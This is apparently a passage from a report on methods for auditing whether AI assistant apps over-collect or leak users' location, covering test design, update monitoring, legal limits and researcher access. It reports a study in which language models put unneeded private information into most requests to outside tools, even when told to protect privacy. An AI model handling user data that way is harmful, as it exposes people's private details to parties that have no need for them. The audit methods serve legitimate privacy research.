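Under the cheaper plan, the assistant's memory can carry a location from one session to another. If a tester asks for a pharmacy near one planted position, the assistant might mention that neighbourhood in a later session on the same account, even with location switched off. Because the positions are unique, the tester could recognise that this one came from an earlier session. Turning off the assistant's memory would reduce the problem, but many users leave it on, so the tester might want to measure both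 settings.

If the maker silently updates the assistant halfway through, only 25 of the 50 clean sessions test the new version, and the upper bound for that version is 11.3 percent instead of 5.8. Running all the conditions in random order, instead of one after another, at least prevents an update from looking like an effect of the permission.

Repeating one question also limits what the result covers. Fifty sessions of "What is 17 times 23?" provide little evidence about requests to translate a letter or write a poem. The tester could instead use ten different questions, each once per city. That covers more kinds of request, but if only certain questions trigger a leak, the sample is effectively ten questions, not 50 sessions.

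### What carries over from ad libraries

The older method works with little change for an ad library or fraud-detection library inside a chatbot app. Auditors set a position, run the app, and see who receives that position. For the assistant itself, most of the differences require some adjustment to the method.

| Difference from an ad library | Does the method still work? | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
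| The recipient is often the assistant's maker | Needs changing | Count transfers to the maker, and judge them by what the request needed |
| The location may be in text or an image | Needs changing | Search for place names and run text recognition on screenshots |
| The user's request and the model's choices trigger the transfer | Needs changing | Replace random taps with fixed requests |
| The same request can lead to different behaviour | Needs changing | Run more repeats and record every version |
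| The assistant remembers earlier sessions | Needs changing | Use fresh accounts and a unique position each time |
| The assistant may really need the location | Needs changing | Compare with requests that need no place |
| Location may come from another app or service | Partly fails | Give related apps, such as Google Maps, a different position |
| Servers pass data to other servers | Fails | Use company records |

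Certificate pinning and the extra encryption around Apple's Private Cloud Compute can also prevent the tester from reading an assistant's traffic, in which case none of these adjustments help. The tester can still list the servers that the phone contacted, but should report the assistant as unreadable rather than clean. Leaving unreadable assistants out of the results would give companies a reason to make their traffic harder to inspect.

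### The objection that an assistant needs location

An assistant needs a user's location to find the nearest pharmacy, so a company could fairly complain if an audit treated every coordinate as a leak. The over-collection rate avoids this by counting only requests that don't need a location. The company could still reasonably reply that attaching the location to every request saves time, because the model that interprets the question usually runs on a server and the phone can't always determine in advance whether the answer will depend on location.

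The server could instead process the question first and request the phone's location only if needed. This adds a round trip between the server and the phone, which normally takes a fraction of a second. A user searching for a pharmacy would hardly notice the delay, and there would be none for arithmetic. Saving that time is therefore a weak reason to send a precise position with every request, though it might justify sending the city.

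Some requests are also hard to classify. "What should I wear today?" depends on the weather, and "Is it too late to call my sister?" depends on the time zone. The tester should ask several people to classify the requests before the test and keep only the ones they agree on.

When a request does need a location, the next question is how precise that location must be. Li and Xu tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday tasks and found that 81 to 88 percent of the models' requests to outside tools contained private information the tool didn't need. When the models were explicitly told to protect privacy, the figure was still 36 to 76 percent. These models are now old, and each figure comes from only 20 tasks, so current assistants may do better or worse.

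Li and Xu's software then rewrote such requests with less detail, for instance by replacing a street address with a city. In 307 live requests, it cut the privacy cost by 81 to 92 percent, and every request remained valid for its task. This is good evidence that much of the detail was unnecessary. The evidence is weaker for maps, where walking directions need a more precise location than a city and the software mishandled a required field in 4 of 20 test scenarios.

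The pharmacy sessions can test whether the assistant needs precise location. The tester already has answers from every city with location off, approximate and precise. People who don't know which setting produced each answer could rate its usefulness. If approximate location gives answers as good as precise location does in Lincoln but not in Manhattan, there is a case for asking for precise location only in Manhattan.

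### Repeating the test after updates

The audit's results would go out of date within months, if not weeks. Websites removed trackers while researchers were still studying them, and Apple has rebuilt Siri since Magid tested it. A smaller version of the test should therefore keep running after the main audit.

One option is to run ten arithmetic sessions a week for each assistant, with precise location allowed. If an update caused the assistant to leak in 20 percent of sessions, there would be an 89 percent chance of detecting it in the first week. A leak in 5 percent of sessions would take about six weeks to find with 95 percent confidence. Any match, new app version, change to the privacy label or new permission would trigger the full test. The permission checker by Nguyen and colleagues, which detects newly installed apps automatically, could help flag these changes.

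The tester should record the app version, operating system, settings and time of every session. *Invisible to the Machine* also logged the exact model version, which is easy through an API, but a phone app may show only a general name or none at all. To find out whether a change came from the app or the server, the tester can keep a copy of the previous app version and run it alongside the new one on the same day. If both behave differently from last week, the server has probably changed. This works only until the maker blocks the old version.

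If tests run regularly, a company could learn to recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. Automated tests from the same few internet addresses would be easy to spot. Chouaki and colleagues found that some websites loaded bot-detection scripts only when the visitor used a VPN. To check whether the company treats the laboratory phones like ordinary users' phones, a few volunteers in each city could run the same requests on their own connections.

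### Legal limits on testing

Testers who record traffic from their own phones and accounts face fairly low legal risk in most countries. The legal position is less certain for invented identities, because many services require accurate details at sign-up. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that creating fake accounts in breach of websites' terms of service would not by itself make researchers guilty of a crime under the country's main anti-hacking law. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

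Getting around certificate pinning raises separate legal questions. American copyright law generally forbids bypassing technical protections on software. It exempts good-faith security research, but the exemption covers the search for security flaws, and an assistant that sends location as its maker intended may not have one. The European Union's Software Directive lets lawful users observe, study and test how a program works, even if a contract forbids it. It is less clear whether they may also alter an app so that it accepts a proxy's certificate. A research group would need legal advice for each country before it started.

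The planted data should be about an invented person, so that a leak can't harm anyone. A volunteer's phone would contain other people's names and addresses. The test should also avoid burdening the services. Jazlan and colleagues sent each chatbot one or two prompts. This design sends 300, which is still far fewer than a busy service handles in a second, but the auditors should spread them out.

### Access for outside researchers

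Some of the obstacles would disappear if companies cooperated. A maker could give approved researchers a version of its app that accepts a proxy's certificate, along with test accounts that don't trigger fraud checks. Apple's special research iPhones are a precedent. But a company may supply a version that behaves better than the public one. To check for this, researchers could run a sample of sessions on ordinary phones and compare the servers contacted and the amount of data sent, which they can see without decrypting anything.

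Regulators can also require access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the kinds of risk to society that the law covers. It applies to services that the European Commission has designated, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so whether it covers a particular chatbot depends on the chatbot's legal status.

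The planted positions could make such requests much more useful. After the test, the researchers would give the company a list of the positions and when the phones sent them. The company, or preferably an independent auditor with access to its systems, would search its logs and report every database, tool and outside company that had received one. Because the positions wouldn't record any real person's movements, the search could be limited to test data and wouldn't expose any users. A subject access request for the same accounts would provide a second list to compare with the first.

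This would cover the map searches and other transfers between servers that phones cannot record, but it would still depend on complete logs. If a company's server had shortened the coordinates or turned them into a street name before passing them on, the auditor would have to search for those forms as well, just as the tester did with the phone's traffic. Girish and colleagues sent their findings on Android libraries to Google and to Spanish, French and EU data protection authorities. Auditors of AI assistants could do the same with their recordings, so that regulators would have specific transfers to ask about.
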